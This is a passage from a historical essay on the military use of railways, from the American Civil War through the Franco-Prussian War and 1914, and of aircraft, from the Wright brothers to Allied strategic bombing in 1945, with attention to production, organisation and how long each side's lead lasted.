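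Railways achieved even more in supplying armies. In 1864 General William Sherman advanced on Atlanta with 100,000 men, who depended on a single-track line running 473 miles back to Louisville, Kentucky. Sherman estimated that the line did the work of 36,800 wagons and 220,800 mules.

Keeping Sherman's railway supply line open took a large organisation. Daniel McCallum, a former railway superintendent, ran the Union's military railways. In January 1864 he had 47 of the 200 locomotives he needed for the lines running from Nashville, and the government required manufacturers to fill his orders first. One of his construction divisions laid 25 miles of track in seven and a half days. When 4,000 Confederate cavalrymen raided Sherman's line that August, they wrecked two miles of track and two bridges, which McCallum's men repaired within days. Sherman took Atlanta by cutting the other railways into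 the city.

Railways decided some campaigns, but Gabel argues that they prolonged the American Civil War, because a defeated army could fall back on its railhead and receive reinforcements before the victors, who were on foot, could finish it off. The Union had better-run railways, but also more people and factories, and it still needed four years to win.

### Prussia against Austria, 1866

After its poor performance in 1850, Prussia made railways part of its military staff's work. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the General Staff in 1857, had sat on the board of a railway company and invested his savings in it. From 1859 the army practised loading trains and moving large units. In 1864 Moltke set up a Railway Section in the General Staff.

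In 1866 he added an executive commission in Berlin that paired an officer with an official from the trade ministry. A similar pair under the commission ran each line the army used. The officer made sure troops had priority, and the civilian could stop the army from demanding something the railway could not do.

In his *Memorandum on a Possible War between Prussia and Austria* of 2 April 1866, Moltke argued that success depended on Prussia deciding to fight before Austria did. He based this largely on a count of railway lines. Prussia could use five lines and have its army near the border in 25 days, while Austria had only one line into Bohemia and would need 45 days to assemble 200,000 men there.

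Moltke calculated that on the 31st day more than 250,000 Prussians would face at most about 174,000 Austrians and Saxons. But by his figures, if Bavaria let Austria use its line from Regensburg to Prague, the enemy could have 240,000 men by the same date, about 66,000 more. He worried much less about Bavaria's army, which numbered only about 40,000 in all.

Between 16 May and 5 June, Prussia moved 197,000 men, 55,000 horses and 5,300 wagons by rail. Austria had started on 21 April but took about six weeks, so it lost a head start of more than three weeks.

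Prussia had five railway lines to Austria's one, but it was not five times as fast, because calling up and equipping soldiers takes time however many trains are available. Austria's delay also had a political cause. Because the government feared revolts, it stationed soldiers far from their home provinces so that they would have no ties to the people they might have to suppress. When the army mobilised, many men therefore had to cross the empire to join their regiments.

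Prussia invaded Bohemia on 23 June and won the main battle, at Königgrätz, on 3 July. The railways let Moltke attack while the Austrian army was still scattered, and Austria lost about 30,000 men in border fights before Königgrätz. By 3 July Austria had gathered 240,000 men there, against a Prussian invasion force of about 254,000, so the railways had not given Moltke a large advantage in numbers on the day.

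The five lines also created a danger, because they ended at points spread along 300 miles of frontier. The Prussians had to advance as three separate armies, and the Austrians might have defeated any one of them while it was isolated. At Königgrätz one of the three arrived late, but it came from the north and struck the Austrian flank.

### Prussia against France, 1870

Accounts of the German concentration in 1870 give slightly different figures. Pratt says that 1,200 trains carried 350,000 men between 24 July and 3 August, on six northern lines and three southern ones. Kelley puts 380,000 men in place by 3 August, 19 days after the mobilisation order. The military history site Weapons and Warfare gives nearly 400,000 men and 18 days. The figures probably differ because Pratt counts the men that trains carried in the last eleven days, while Kelley adds up the strength of the three armies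 that invaded France.

The French started eight days before the Germans but lost their lead. Their first troop train left Paris on 16 July, within a day of the order, and the railways had carried 187,000 men towards the frontier by 26 July and 300,000 by 4 August. On Pratt's figures, that is about 15,000 men a day over the whole period, compared with about 32,000 a day for the Germans once their main movement began.

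The quality of the tracks does not explain this. The military historian Martin van Creveld, quoted in another article on Weapons and Warfare, thought the French network of 1870 better than the German "on practically every account". Germany had somewhat more line, but a larger share of it was single-track, according to *The Great Train Race* (Mitchell, 1992). French engineers enforced stricter building standards, which made lines more expensive but also more useful to an army.

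France lacked the organisation to use its railways. Prussia called up its reservists and brought each regiment to full strength before putting it on a train. France moved regiments to the frontier while still bringing them up to strength. One regiment might arrive at the station with a third as many men as another, so some trains left almost empty and others did not have room for everyone.

Reservists travelled around looking for their units, and some gave up. In August the authorities had to protect Reims station against 4,000 to 5,000 stray soldiers who wanted to plunder the supply wagons. Senior officers had the same problem, and one general telegraphed from Belfort that he could find neither his brigade nor his divisional commander.

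The station at Metz could unload 930 wagons a day, but the local supply troops refused to do the work, first because they had no orders and then because the regiments might be moving on. Wagons filled the sidings and then the main lines. The chief supply officer asked Paris for a million rations, though some of what he needed may have been in the wagons outside. By the end of the war the Germans had captured about 16,000 French railway wagons, many of them loaded.

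A commission under Marshal Niel had proposed better arrangements in 1869, but France went to war in 1870 under regulations that had already failed in 1859. Prussia had been rehearsing, and it cut the time its plan needed to concentrate the army from 32 days in November 1867 to 24 a year later and 20 by 1870. Prussia could not have rebuilt its network in three years, so most of the improvement probably came from planning. Line commissions and rehearsals were among the complementary changes that made railways useful in war, much as new layouts made electric motors useful in factories.

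### Supply beyond the railhead

Van Creveld objected that railways did little for the Prussians once the armies had started marching. *Some Thoughts on van Creveld's "Supplying War"*, Book and Sword's review of his 1977 book, sets out the argument. Until late in the nineteenth century, an army could carry the ammunition it needed and find food in the countryside, as long as it kept moving. In the whole war of 1870–71, Prussian infantrymen fired an average of 56 rounds each and Prussian guns 199 rounds each, which the review says was less than the army took with it.

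This seems true for rifles but not for artillery. By Kelley's figures, each corps set out with 157 shells per gun. The average gun fired more than that, so the army must have got the rest elsewhere.

Van Creveld's claims about food are better supported. In 1866 Berlin bakers made bread for troops in Bohemia, and railway companies rushed it to the frontier, where nobody had arranged to unload it. About 18,000 tons of provisions went to waste. Many Prussians fought at Königgrätz without having eaten, and Kelley thinks this may help explain why Moltke ordered a day of rest instead of a pursuit.

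The same thing happened in 1870. The timetable put fighting troops on the first trains and their supply columns on the last, and Moltke refused to change it when commanders complained of shortages. On 5 September, 2,322 loaded railway wagons were standing on five lines with enough food to feed the Second Army for 26 days. The First Army started the war with 2,000 road wagons and had 20 left by mid-October.

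The invasion survived because it took place at harvest time in rich farming country. As the Second Army marched from Metz to the area south of Paris, its men and horses consumed about 6,500 tons of food and fodder. The land along the way held 100,000 tons of flour and about as much fodder.

The army could no longer live off the land once it stopped moving in September, when about 200,000 men surrounded Paris and soon needed more than the district could provide. French fortresses still blocked the railways behind the army. Toul and Strasbourg surrendered late that month, but the French had blown up bridges and tunnels, and trains could not reach the Paris area until late November. Moltke sent thousands of soldiers to bring in the French harvest. He also had to wait for a railway to bring up the heavy guns to bombard the city.

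Van Creveld's objection therefore limits how much can be credited to railways, but it does not apply to the concentration of troops. Trains put about 380,000 men on the French frontier in under three weeks, and by 2 September Moltke had trapped one of the two main French armies in Metz and captured the other, along with the emperor, at Sedan. If those armies had retreated and held out until winter, Prussia's poor supply arrangements might have done it much more harm.

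### Rifles, guns and numbers

Campaign histories can show that trains brought an army to the right place first, but not whether it would have won if it had arrived a week later, because weapons, numbers and commanders also differed.

In 1866 the Prussians had a breech-loading rifle, the needle gun, that fired about four times as fast as Austrian muzzle-loaders. Prussian soldiers could also reload lying down, while Austrians usually had to stand. Austria suffered 24,000 battle casualties to Prussia's 9,000. A difference that large suggests Prussia might have won even if Austria had assembled its army sooner.

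By 1870 the French had a better rifle than the Prussians, but the Prussians had better artillery and more men. Understanding Society's *The Franco-Prussian War* (2009) singles out the precision and firepower of their Krupp guns. Moltke had 380,000 men on the frontier and kept another 95,000 in reserve in case Austria or another power intervened. Prussia and its allies raised these men through conscription and could use them quickly because of the railways.

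Prussia won both wars even though the advantage in rifles changed sides between them, so the needle gun cannot be the whole explanation. Prussia had the better railway organisation each time, but it also had Moltke, a strong General Staff and opponents who made serious mistakes, and two wars are too few to separate these causes.

Historians may also give the winner too much credit for planning because they know who won. Pratt, who wrote in wartime Britain and disliked Germany, called the perfection of German railway arrangements in 1870 a fiction. His evidence on supply supports this, but his own figures show that the concentration of troops went well.

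### France catches up, 1871–1914

In November 1872 France set up a military railway commission, with members from the army, the navy, the public works ministry and the railway companies. It adopted the Prussian principle that an officer and a railwayman should act together at every level. By 1883 the government had issued 17 laws, decrees and instructions on the subject, and in 1884 it combined them into a single system.

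A law of 1875 had also created military sections of railway employees that could run lines close to the front. There were eventually ten sections, each with 1,466 men. A separate regiment of railway troops practised by operating about forty miles of ordinary line between Chartres and Orléans. Germany replaced its wartime regulations in 1872 and kept revising the new ones until they were so complicated that few officers studied them. It issued a simpler version in 1899.

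Mitchell calls railway building before 1914 a race between France and Germany. France's main effort was the Freycinet Plan of the late 1870s, named after the minister of public works. It designated nearly 8,000 km of line as a network of general interest, which in Mitchell's view was also a covert military network. Average construction rose from 587 km a year in 1868–79 to 1,128 km in 1880–85. The plan slowed after a stock market crash in 1882, and in 1893–1906 France added only 322 km a year.

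Germany ended the period with more track than France and a much stronger railway industry. Its factories made about 1,500 locomotives a year, while French factories made barely 500 in 1911. From about 1900, French companies bought a third of their engines from Germany. Mitchell concludes that German strength threatened to overwhelm France by every measure, including railways.

That view is too pessimistic about mobilisation. France needed enough lines to its eastern frontier, enough wagons and a workable plan, and it could run German locomotives as well as its own. Germany had more territory to cover and also had to prepare for war with Russia.

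More track was not always an advantage. Businessmen on both sides of the border wanted a railway through the Vosges mountains, which separated German Alsace from France. French military planners rejected all nine proposed routes because a German army could have used them to reach the fortress of Épinal.

### Railways from 1914 to 1918

France and Germany both began to mobilise at the start of August 1914 and had their main armies in position by about the 18th. France did not repeat the chaos at Metz. In 1915 Pratt judged the French railways fully equal to the German ones. He was hardly neutral, but the speed of the French concentration supports his judgement.

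The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that railway timetables helped to cause the First World War. Once a country had started to mobilise, it could not stop without disrupting its plans and losing an opportunity that might not return. The National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* contrasts this with the view that the alliances between the powers mattered more and that railways were only a catalyst. The two explanations are compatible, because timetables can explain why each government was afraid to mobilise second but not why a crisis in the Balkans involved France and Germany.

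In the opening campaign, railways came to favour the defenders. The German right wing marched through Belgium into northern France and left its railheads far behind, because retreating troops had damaged the lines. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, still had a working network behind his front, and in late August and early September he used it to move troops from the eastern frontier to the Paris region, where they helped form a new Sixth Army. It attacked the German flank at the Battle of the Marne, and the Germans retreated. The transfers helped make the attack possible, but the Germans also retreated because they were exhausted and had let a gap open between two of their armies.

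By then armies depended much more on railways than in 1870, because they were larger and modern guns used far more shells than an army could carry with it. Van Creveld's argument about living off the countryside therefore no longer applied to ammunition. Starostina, in *French Railway Companies and the Great War*, reports that the French army also needed 2,000 head of cattle and 600 tons of frozen meat every day.

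Some historians cited by Starostina think railways prolonged the First World War, for much the same reason as in the American Civil War. When an attack broke through the trenches, the defenders could bring reserves by train, while the attackers had to advance on foot over ground they had just shelled. In March 1918 German troops advanced about forty miles towards Amiens, a major railway junction, but they outran their supplies, Allied reserves arrived, and the Germans failed to take the city.

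### How long Prussia's lead lasted

Railways first helped to decide a war between great powers in 1866, which was 36 years after the Liverpool and Manchester line opened. If the American Civil War counts as the first case, the lag is a little over 30 years. The economic benefit came at about the same time, since Crafts found that railways added most to British growth between 1850 and 1870.

Prussia's lead time is harder to measure, because France and Germany did not fight again until 1914. France adopted its first general regulation for military railways in 1874, but the army found it defective because it did not cover the roads beyond the railhead. The system was reasonably complete on paper by 1884, and a decree of 1889 defined the railway sections as permanent military units. If France first became able to match a German concentration of troops between 1884 and 1889, Prussia's lead lasted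 18 to 23 years from 1866. About 20 years is a fair estimate, but the lead could have been as short as eight years if the 1874 rules would have worked well enough. It was certainly over by 1914, after 48 years.

Prussia gained its lead by assembling an army a few weeks sooner than Austria and delivering it in better order than France, though Britain had invented railways and France arguably had the best track in 1870. This advantage was probably close to decisive, because the main battles came within weeks of the first shots. Prussia used it to exclude Austria from German affairs, unite the German states and take Alsace and part of Lorraine. France recovered this territory only in 1918, at least three decades after it had caught up in organising its railways for war.

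## Aircraft in war, from the Wright brothers to 1945

Armies found a use for aircraft much sooner after their invention than they had for railways. Pilots were reporting the movements of the German armies in Belgium and France less than eleven years after the Wright brothers' first flight in December 1903, but aircraft did not decide a campaign until much later.

### From Kitty Hawk to the Marne

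After the US Army bought its first aeroplane in 1909, it sent the machine to Texas with a young officer, Benjamin Foulois. He had orders to teach himself to fly it and did so with advice that Orville Wright sent by letter, according to Frandsen's *The Birth of American Airpower in World War I*.

The Italian pilot Giulio Gavotti made the first bombing raid from an aeroplane in November 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire over Libya. He dropped a few small bombs by hand on camps near Tripoli. *Air Warfare*, a scholarly survey from 1914-1918-online, describes aircraft as having a limited effect in that war and in the Balkan Wars that followed.

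In 1914 aircraft mattered for reconnaissance. At the start of September, Allied airmen saw the German right wing turn to pass east of Paris, which exposed its flank to the Sixth Army that Joffre had assembled partly by rail. Joffre praised his airmen after the Battle of the Marne, but cavalry patrols and intercepted radio messages had given him similar information, so he might have seen the opportunity without aircraft. German pilots had also detected his counter-attack before it came.

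Once the armies had dug trenches, aircraft became the main way to see behind enemy lines. The British pieced together aerial photographs to plan their attack at Neuve Chapelle in March 1915. Observers also corrected artillery fire by reporting where each shell fell, using positions on an imaginary clock face centred on the target. Artillery caused most of the war's casualties, so this was probably the most valuable work aircraft did. Fighters developed largely to protect their own side's observers or to stop the enemy's.

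### How the inventing country fell behind

In October 1905 Wilbur Wright flew 24 miles, much further than anyone else could. The brothers then stopped flying for two and a half years while they looked for a buyer, and the US Army turned down their first offers. Wilbur first showed the aeroplane to the French public in August 1908. Less than a year later Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in an aeroplane of his own design. The Wrights' technical lead lasted about six years and ended before any army gained anything from aircraft, so it never gave the United States a military advantage.

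Between 1908 and 1913 France and Germany each spent more than $20 million on military aviation, while the United States spent less than half a million. The French government already owned 30 aircraft and had 52 military pilots in 1910, according to *Wings of War* (Purdy, 1992), an account of the historian John Morrow's research.

Many histories blame a patent dispute for America's decline in aviation. The Wrights had a broad patent on their system of control, and in 1909 they sued Glenn Curtiss, who became the country's leading manufacturer. A judge ruled for them in 1913. According to these histories, other firms were afraid to build aeroplanes that might infringe the patent, and the industry stagnated until the government intervened.

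Katznelson and Howells reject this account in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up* (2015). Their summary of the research, *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (Oxford University Press, 2014), says that the Wrights licensed their patent widely and never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing. Production, patenting and investment were all rising before 1917. They trace the hold-up story to letters that officials wrote in 1917 to persuade Congress to let the government use patented inventions cheaply. Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (2015) replies that one of their main claims is inaccurate and defends the older view.

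The patent probably did some harm, since lawsuits took up the two leading firms' time and money. But the Wrights also had patents in Europe, where the industry grew quickly. A lack of orders did more harm. Hush-Kit's *Those litigious men in their flying machines* (2020) accepts that the dispute mattered but also blames the army, which left aviation to its under-resourced Signal Corps and had no proper plan for buying aircraft.

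The government ended the dispute with a patent pool, an arrangement in which manufacturers share their patents for a fixed fee. In February 1917 the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a federal research body, asked manufacturers to list their patents. According to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, the company that then owned the Wright patent wanted a 5 percent royalty, and the committee proposed 1.25 percent. *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma* dates the association that ran the pool to 24 July 1917 and says the pool soon held nearly 200 patents. The pool lasted until 1975.

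Katznelson and Howells put the final royalty for the Wright patent at 1 percent. They suspect that such low payments discouraged invention, since patenting fell and aircraft sales hardly grew over the next ten years. The end of wartime orders and the sale of surplus aircraft could explain both trends equally well.

When the United States declared war in April 1917, its army had 26 qualified pilots. USGenNet's *Let's Look at the Record* counts 55 aeroplanes, all trainers, 51 of them obsolete and the other four nearly so. The army had sent eight unarmed aeroplanes to Mexico in 1916, but they were too weak and unreliable for reconnaissance and ended up carrying messages.

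Money stopped being the problem within months, when Congress voted $640 million for aviation, the largest appropriation it had ever made. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the plan was to buy 22,625 aircraft and 45,200 engines by the end of 1918 from an industry that had built only about 200 aircraft in the preceding years.

A mission under Raynal Bolling, a US Steel lawyer and keen aviator, went to Europe to choose designs and found that American technology was too far behind to catch up in time. European designers worked near the front and could change an aeroplane as soon as pilots complained. American factories received drawings of models that might be out of date before production began. Bolling therefore ordered 5,000 combat aircraft and 875 trainers from France. Roads to the Great War (2021) describes the deal as an exchange in which America supplied tools and materials.

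Frandsen lists the front-line aircraft that American forces in France received:

| Country of manufacture | Aircraft |
|---|---|
| France | 4,791 |
| United States | 1,216 |
| Britain | 261 |
| Italy | 19 |

France thus supplied 76 percent of them, including some types the French did not want. The first American squadrons flew the Nieuport 28, which tended to lose the fabric from its upper wing in a dive, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Over There*.

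All the American-made aircraft at the front were of foreign design, mainly the British DH-4. The Doughboy Foundation's *American Failure* reports that American firms built 4,846 DH-4s before the war ended, out of more than 12,000 on order. American firms did better with engines, because Ford, Packard and other car makers could mass-produce them. They made 20,748 Liberty engines, though the quality varied. Airframes were harder to produce because they still needed craftsmen, and American factories had learned to work without them.

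### Production and short-lived leads, 1914–18

Estimates of how many aircraft each country had in 1914 vary widely. Airminded's *Measuring apples and oranges* (2010) explains that some historians count only aircraft ready for front-line use and some include naval aircraft. The ranges below combine figures from Purdy, Airminded and the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *World War I Begins*. The figures for the smaller producers are less reliable because they come from Schools History and from an encyclopedia quoted in an online forum, *WOFF development update 9 April 2020* (2020).

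| Country | Aircraft in August 1914 | Built during the war |
|---|---|---|
| France | 136–160 | 52,000–68,000 |
| Germany | 180–246 | 45,000–49,000 |
| Britain | 48–113 | 45,000–58,000 |
| Italy | no figure | 20,000 |
| United States | under 12 | 15,000 |
| Austria-Hungary | 35 | 5,400 |
| Russia | 300 | 4,700 |

Russia may have started the war with the most aircraft, but it built the fewest of any country in the table. France became the largest producer because it could make engines. It had the largest car industry in Europe, and in 1915 the government brought car manufacturers into aircraft engine production. France built about 88,000 engines during the war, or 1.7 for each of the 52,000 aircraft in Purdy's account. Britain and Germany each built no more than 41,000 engines, fewer than one per aircraft, and Britain used many French ones. The Allied blockade also left Germany short of materials.

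War orders paid for rapid improvement. *The War in the Air* lists the BE2c, a typical British aircraft of 1914, with a 90-horsepower engine and a top speed of 72 miles per hour, and the SE5a of 1917 with 200 horsepower and a top speed of 138. Wood-and-fabric aircraft needed little special tooling, so a new design could reach the front within months.

Rivals learned from one another's aircraft just as fast. In April 1915 the French pilot Roland Garros came down behind German lines in an aeroplane whose machine gun fired through the propeller. Steel wedges on the blades deflected bullets that hit them. The Germans showed the device to Anthony Fokker, whose company improved on it with a gun timed to fire between the blades. The new gun was in action by that summer. In 1917 the British Sopwith triplane impressed German pilots so much that Fokker had his own triplane at the front about six months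 later. Wells (2016), in *Aircraft, Fighter and Pursuit*, describes Fokker's triplane as a copy.

Control of the air therefore changed hands repeatedly:

| Side ahead | Approximate period | Source of the lead | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | August 1915 to early 1916 | Fokker monoplane with a timed gun | French Nieuport 11 and British DH.2 |
| France and Britain | Spring to autumn 1916 | Better fighters, massed in their own units | Albatros fighters in new German squadrons |
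| Germany | Autumn 1916 to early summer 1917 | Albatros fighters and better-trained pilots | New British fighters and better British training |

Each lead lasted six to nine months and came only partly from a better aeroplane. At Verdun in early 1916, the Germans gathered 168 fighters to keep French aircraft away. The French responded by freeing their fighters from escort work and sending them out in groups to hunt German aircraft.

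Even a large lead in the air did not decide the fighting on the ground. In April 1917 the British lost about 245 aircraft around Arras, while the Germans lost only 66. British crews still kept photographing trenches and directing artillery, and the Canadian Corps took Vimy Ridge that month.

In 1918 Germany had perhaps the best fighter of the war, the Fokker D.VII, but by then the Allies had too many aircraft for one good design to restore German control of the air. The Allies used aircraft together with tanks, infantry and artillery in their final offensives. The Royal Flying Corps began the war with 1,244 people, and its successor, the Royal Air Force, had 291,748 by October 1918. Morrow still concludes that air power did not determine the outcome, which seems right, since the Allies also had more men, more guns and a blockade.

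### Forecasts of victory by bombing

German airships and, from 1917, Gotha bombers killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the war. After the first daylight raids on London caused a public outcry, the government asked General Jan Smuts to investigate, and he recommended an independent air force. He suggested that long-range bombing might one day become the main form of war, though he had very little evidence for this.

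Giulio Douhet, an Italian officer, developed this idea in *The Command of the Air* (1921). He argued that bombers could fly over armies and navies, that no defence could stop them, and that explosives, fire and poison gas would soon make the people of a bombed city demand peace. He concluded that a country should spend its money on bombers, strike first and merely hold its borders on the ground. William Mitchell, who had commanded American air units in France, campaigned for a separate air force in the United States. British air officers held similar views about bombing, partly because these justified keeping the RAF independent when budgets were tight.

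Experience already gave some reason for doubt. By 1918 Britain had linked observers, guns, searchlights and fighters into a network that could defeat bombers by day or night. Losses had forced the Germans to switch their Gotha bombers to night raids and eventually to stop attacking London.

British planners assumed that each ton of bombs would kill or wound 50 people, a figure they took from a small number of raids in the First World War. In 1937 they expected a German attack to kill 600,000 people in its first two months. German bombing killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the whole of the Second World War. The official American survey of the bombing later estimated that at least 305,000 people were killed and 780,000 wounded in Germany. If about half of the 2.7 million tons that the Allies dropped in Europe fell on Germany, this is 0.8 casualties per ton, less than a fiftieth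 of what the British had assumed.

Between the wars, governments supported aviation by subsidising airlines such as Imperial Airways and Germany's Luft Hansa. They wanted fast mail, prestige, and a reserve of pilots and factories. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany an air force, so Luft Hansa was useful for training crews. Airliners and bombers shared many requirements, such as metal structures and reliable engines, and the Junkers 52 served as both. By 1939 the fastest fighters in service flew at about 350 miles per hour, two and a half times as fast as those of 1918.

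### France and Britain, 1940

Germany built its new air force, the Luftwaffe, mainly to help the army win short campaigns. On 13 May 1940, bombers and dive-bombers attacked French positions on the River Meuse at Sedan for most of the day. They destroyed few guns, but French gunners took cover, telephone lines broke and some reservists fled. German infantry crossed the river that afternoon. Tanks followed and reached the Channel a week later.

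Aircraft were only one reason for Germany's quick victory in France in 1940. The French had put weak divisions at Sedan and reacted slowly once the Germans had crossed the Meuse. But the German tanks had outrun most of their artillery and relied on air attack instead. Although the campaign lasted only six weeks, the Luftwaffe lost about 1,400 aircraft.

The Luftwaffe then needed to defeat the RAF before Germany could invade Britain. It had more aircraft, but the RAF knew where many of them were. In February 1935 the physicist Robert Watson-Watt had shown that an aircraft reflects radio waves strongly enough for a receiver to detect it. By the summer of 1940 a chain of radar stations covered Britain's southern and eastern coasts. They sent out radio pulses and timed the echoes to find the distance of aircraft up to about 100 miles away. They also gave a rough estimate of the aircraft's direction,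 height and number.

The stations telephoned their readings to a room at Bentley Priory, north-west of London, where staff compared them and removed duplicates. They passed the result to regional and local control rooms, which tracked each raid on a large map. The radar faced out to sea, so volunteers with binoculars followed the bombers over land. A local controller then chose which squadrons to send up and guided them by radio.

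Radar's early warning mattered because a Spitfire needed eight to ten minutes to reach 20,000 feet, while a bomber could cross from Calais to Dover in about six. Without radar, the RAF would have had to keep fighters in the air all day, wearing out pilots and engines, or let them take off too late. Germany also had good radar sets, but in 1940 it had not connected them to its fighters as Britain had. The British had practised interception from 1936, before most of the radar stations existed, and could build on their methods from 1918. Because much of the organisation around it was ready, radar helped in war about five years after its first demonstration.

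Between July and October 1940 the Luftwaffe lost about 1,900 aircraft and RAF Fighter Command about 1,000. British factories were making nearly 500 fighters a month, about twice as many as German factories. British pilots who parachuted to safety could fly again the next day, while German pilots who came down in Britain were taken prisoner. Germany's main fighter had fuel for only a short time over London, so it could not protect the bombers properly.

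Germany postponed the invasion in September and never attempted it. The Germans would not sail without control of the air. The Royal Navy was much stronger than the German navy and might have stopped the landing even if Germany had controlled the air.

The Germans turned to bombing British cities at night, which came close to a test of Douhet's theory. The raids killed more than 40,000 people by May 1941. Britain did not ask for peace, and it built a third more aircraft in 1941 than in 1940.

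### The production race

Wikipedia's *World War II aircraft production* gives these figures, rounded here to thousands of aircraft:

| Country | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 6 | 26 | 48 | 86 | 96 |
| Soviet Union | 10 | 11 | 16 | 25 | 34 | 40 |
| Britain | 8 | 15 | 20 | 24 | 26 | 26 |
| Germany | 8 | 11 | 12 | 16 | 26 | 40 |
| Japan | 4 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 17 | 28 |

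Germany lost its early advantage partly because it expected a short war. Investigators for the official American bombing survey, whose summary reports are reprinted in *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (Air University Press, 1987), found minutes from 1941 in which the Luftwaffe's chief of staff, Hans Jeschonnek, opposed increasing fighter production. He said he would not know what to do with more than 360 fighters a month. By September 1944 Germany was accepting 3,375 a month, but it was too late to regain control of the air.

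The United States depended on French aircraft in 1918 but was the largest producer from 1941 onwards. Its car makers had time to prepare, unlike in the First World War, and French and British orders had helped factories expand before America entered the Second. Losing the early technical lead did no lasting damage to its industry. *The Numerical History of Airplanes Manufacturing in XX Century* (2018) estimates that the United States built about four-ninths of the aeroplanes made in the twentieth century.

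Aircraft production totals only partly explain the Allies' success in the air. The three Allies together built four times as many aircraft as Germany and Japan in 1942, but only 2.4 times as many in 1944, when they were winning easily. The totals count a single-engined fighter the same as a four-engined bomber, and by 1944 Germany was building mostly fighters. Germany also lacked the fuel and trained pilots to use them. Its new fighter pilots that year entered combat with less than half the flying hours of new Allied pilots.

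### What bombing did to Germany

President Roosevelt ordered the Strategic Bombing Survey in 1944. It had posts for 300 civilians, 350 officers and 500 enlisted men. Its staff followed the armies into Germany, inspected several hundred factories and towns, and questioned surviving leaders, but they could not visit targets in Soviet-held territory.

The RAF began with small daylight raids on factories, but lost too many aircraft and switched to bombing at night, when its crews could seldom find a factory. A British study in 1941 found that only one in three of the aircraft that reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. From 1942 the RAF mainly attacked whole cities. American crews bombed by day and aimed at particular plants, but only about 20 percent of their bombs fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point.

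City raids before the autumn of 1944 did not substantially reduce German war production. Output recovered within a few weeks of most raids, because factories usually stood on the edges of towns. The attack on Hamburg in July and August 1943 alarmed German leaders most and destroyed about a third of the city's houses. The Survey cited German estimates of 60,000 to 100,000 dead, though later historians put the number nearer 40,000. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, warned Hitler that more attacks of that kind might end the war, but the RAF could not repeat the result often enough. Germans lost faith in victory, but they lived in a police state and mostly went on working.

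Attacks on a single industry also disappointed at first. About half of Germany's ball bearings came from around Schweinfurt. A raid in August 1943 cut output there to 35 percent of its earlier level by September, but 36 of the 200 American bombers did not return. In another raid in October, the Americans lost 62 of 228. They then stayed away for four months, while the Germans spread production across more sites, used up stocks and redesigned equipment to need fewer bearings. The Survey found no measurable effect on essential war production.

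In February 1944 the Americans attacked German aircraft factories in force. The raids did not stop production, which was higher in March than it had been in January, but they forced the Luftwaffe into battles with losses it could not sustain. The bombers now had the long-range P-51 fighter with them, and its pilots had orders to seek out German fighters instead of only guarding the bombers. The Americans claimed to have destroyed more than 1,100 German fighters in each of the first three months of the year. Such claims usually run high, but German generals told the Survey that they had only 80 aircraft ready to oppose the Normandy landings on 6 June.

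Bombers could then attack the same targets repeatedly until they stayed out of operation. Germany's synthetic oil plants, which made fuel from coal, produced 316,000 tons a month before the main attacks and 17,000 tons in September 1944. Their output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. The largest plant, at Leuna, restarted repeatedly, sometimes within days. It took 22 attacks and 18,328 tons of bombs to hold it to an average of 9 percent of capacity, but those bombs made up less than 1 percent of the tonnage dropped in Europe. In early 1945 the Germans gathered 1,200 tanks to stop the Soviet army on the Vistula but lacked the fuel to move them.

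Attacks on railways and canals did even more damage to the economy as a whole. The number of wagons loaded on German railways fell from about 900,000 in one week of August 1944 to 214,000 in one week of March 1945. Factories ran out of parts and then of coal.

The investigators thought that Allied planners had overlooked one target, Germany's power stations. Electricity was short throughout the war, but the planners left the stations alone because they believed that Germany could switch current from one region to another. The Survey estimated that destroying 45 large power stations would have removed almost 40 percent of Germany's generating capacity.

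### The dispute over how much bombing contributed

The Survey concluded that "Allied air power was decisive in the war in Western Europe." This verdict covers everything that aircraft did, including hunting submarines and supporting armies. Supporters of bombing have quoted it ever since, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The United States Strategic Bombing Survey* presents it as clear-cut. However, the Allied plan relied on invasion to win the war, and the Survey noted that the effects of economic collapse had not fully reached the front when Allied troops overran it.

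Some directors of the Strategic Bombing Survey doubted that bombing had achieved much. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had to fight to keep his report from being rewritten, according to an account cited in *Strategic Bombing Survey (Europe)*. German arms production had tripled under Speer despite the raids. Galbraith and another director, George Ball, suspected that burning central Hamburg had helped war industry, because waiters and shop assistants who lost their jobs could go to work in factories.

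Rising production does not prove that bombing failed, since it might have risen further without the raids. The historian Richard Overy cites German officials who calculated in January 1945 that bombing had caused Germany to produce 35 percent fewer tanks, 31 percent fewer aircraft and 42 percent fewer lorries than planned in 1944. He also stresses that about two million people were working in air defence and clearing up, and that thousands of heavy guns were used against aircraft instead of Soviet tanks. The officials may have exaggerated the lost production, because their plans were ambitious and bombing was a convenient excuse, but the diversion of guns and fighters is stronger evidence that the raids had an effect.

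The Allies also diverted a large share of their war production to their air forces, 40 to 50 percent in Britain and 35 percent in the United States. They lost nearly 160,000 airmen and 40,000 aircraft in the air war in Europe. It is impossible to establish whether the same effort would have done more if it had gone into tanks, landing craft or long-range aircraft over the Atlantic.

The evidence that bombing was effective is strongest for the last year of the war, when attacks on oil and transport crippled the German army. But Germany had already lost at Stalingrad and Kursk by then, and the Soviet army was doing most of the fighting on land. The evidence is weakest for the city raids before 1944, although they did keep guns and fighters in Germany.

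Japan's defeat came closer to Douhet's forecast, because the country surrendered without an invasion, with about two million troops still at home. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey (1946) estimated that nine months of air attack, including the atomic bombs, killed some 330,000 people. The Survey judged that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945 even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet declaration of war or any planned invasion.

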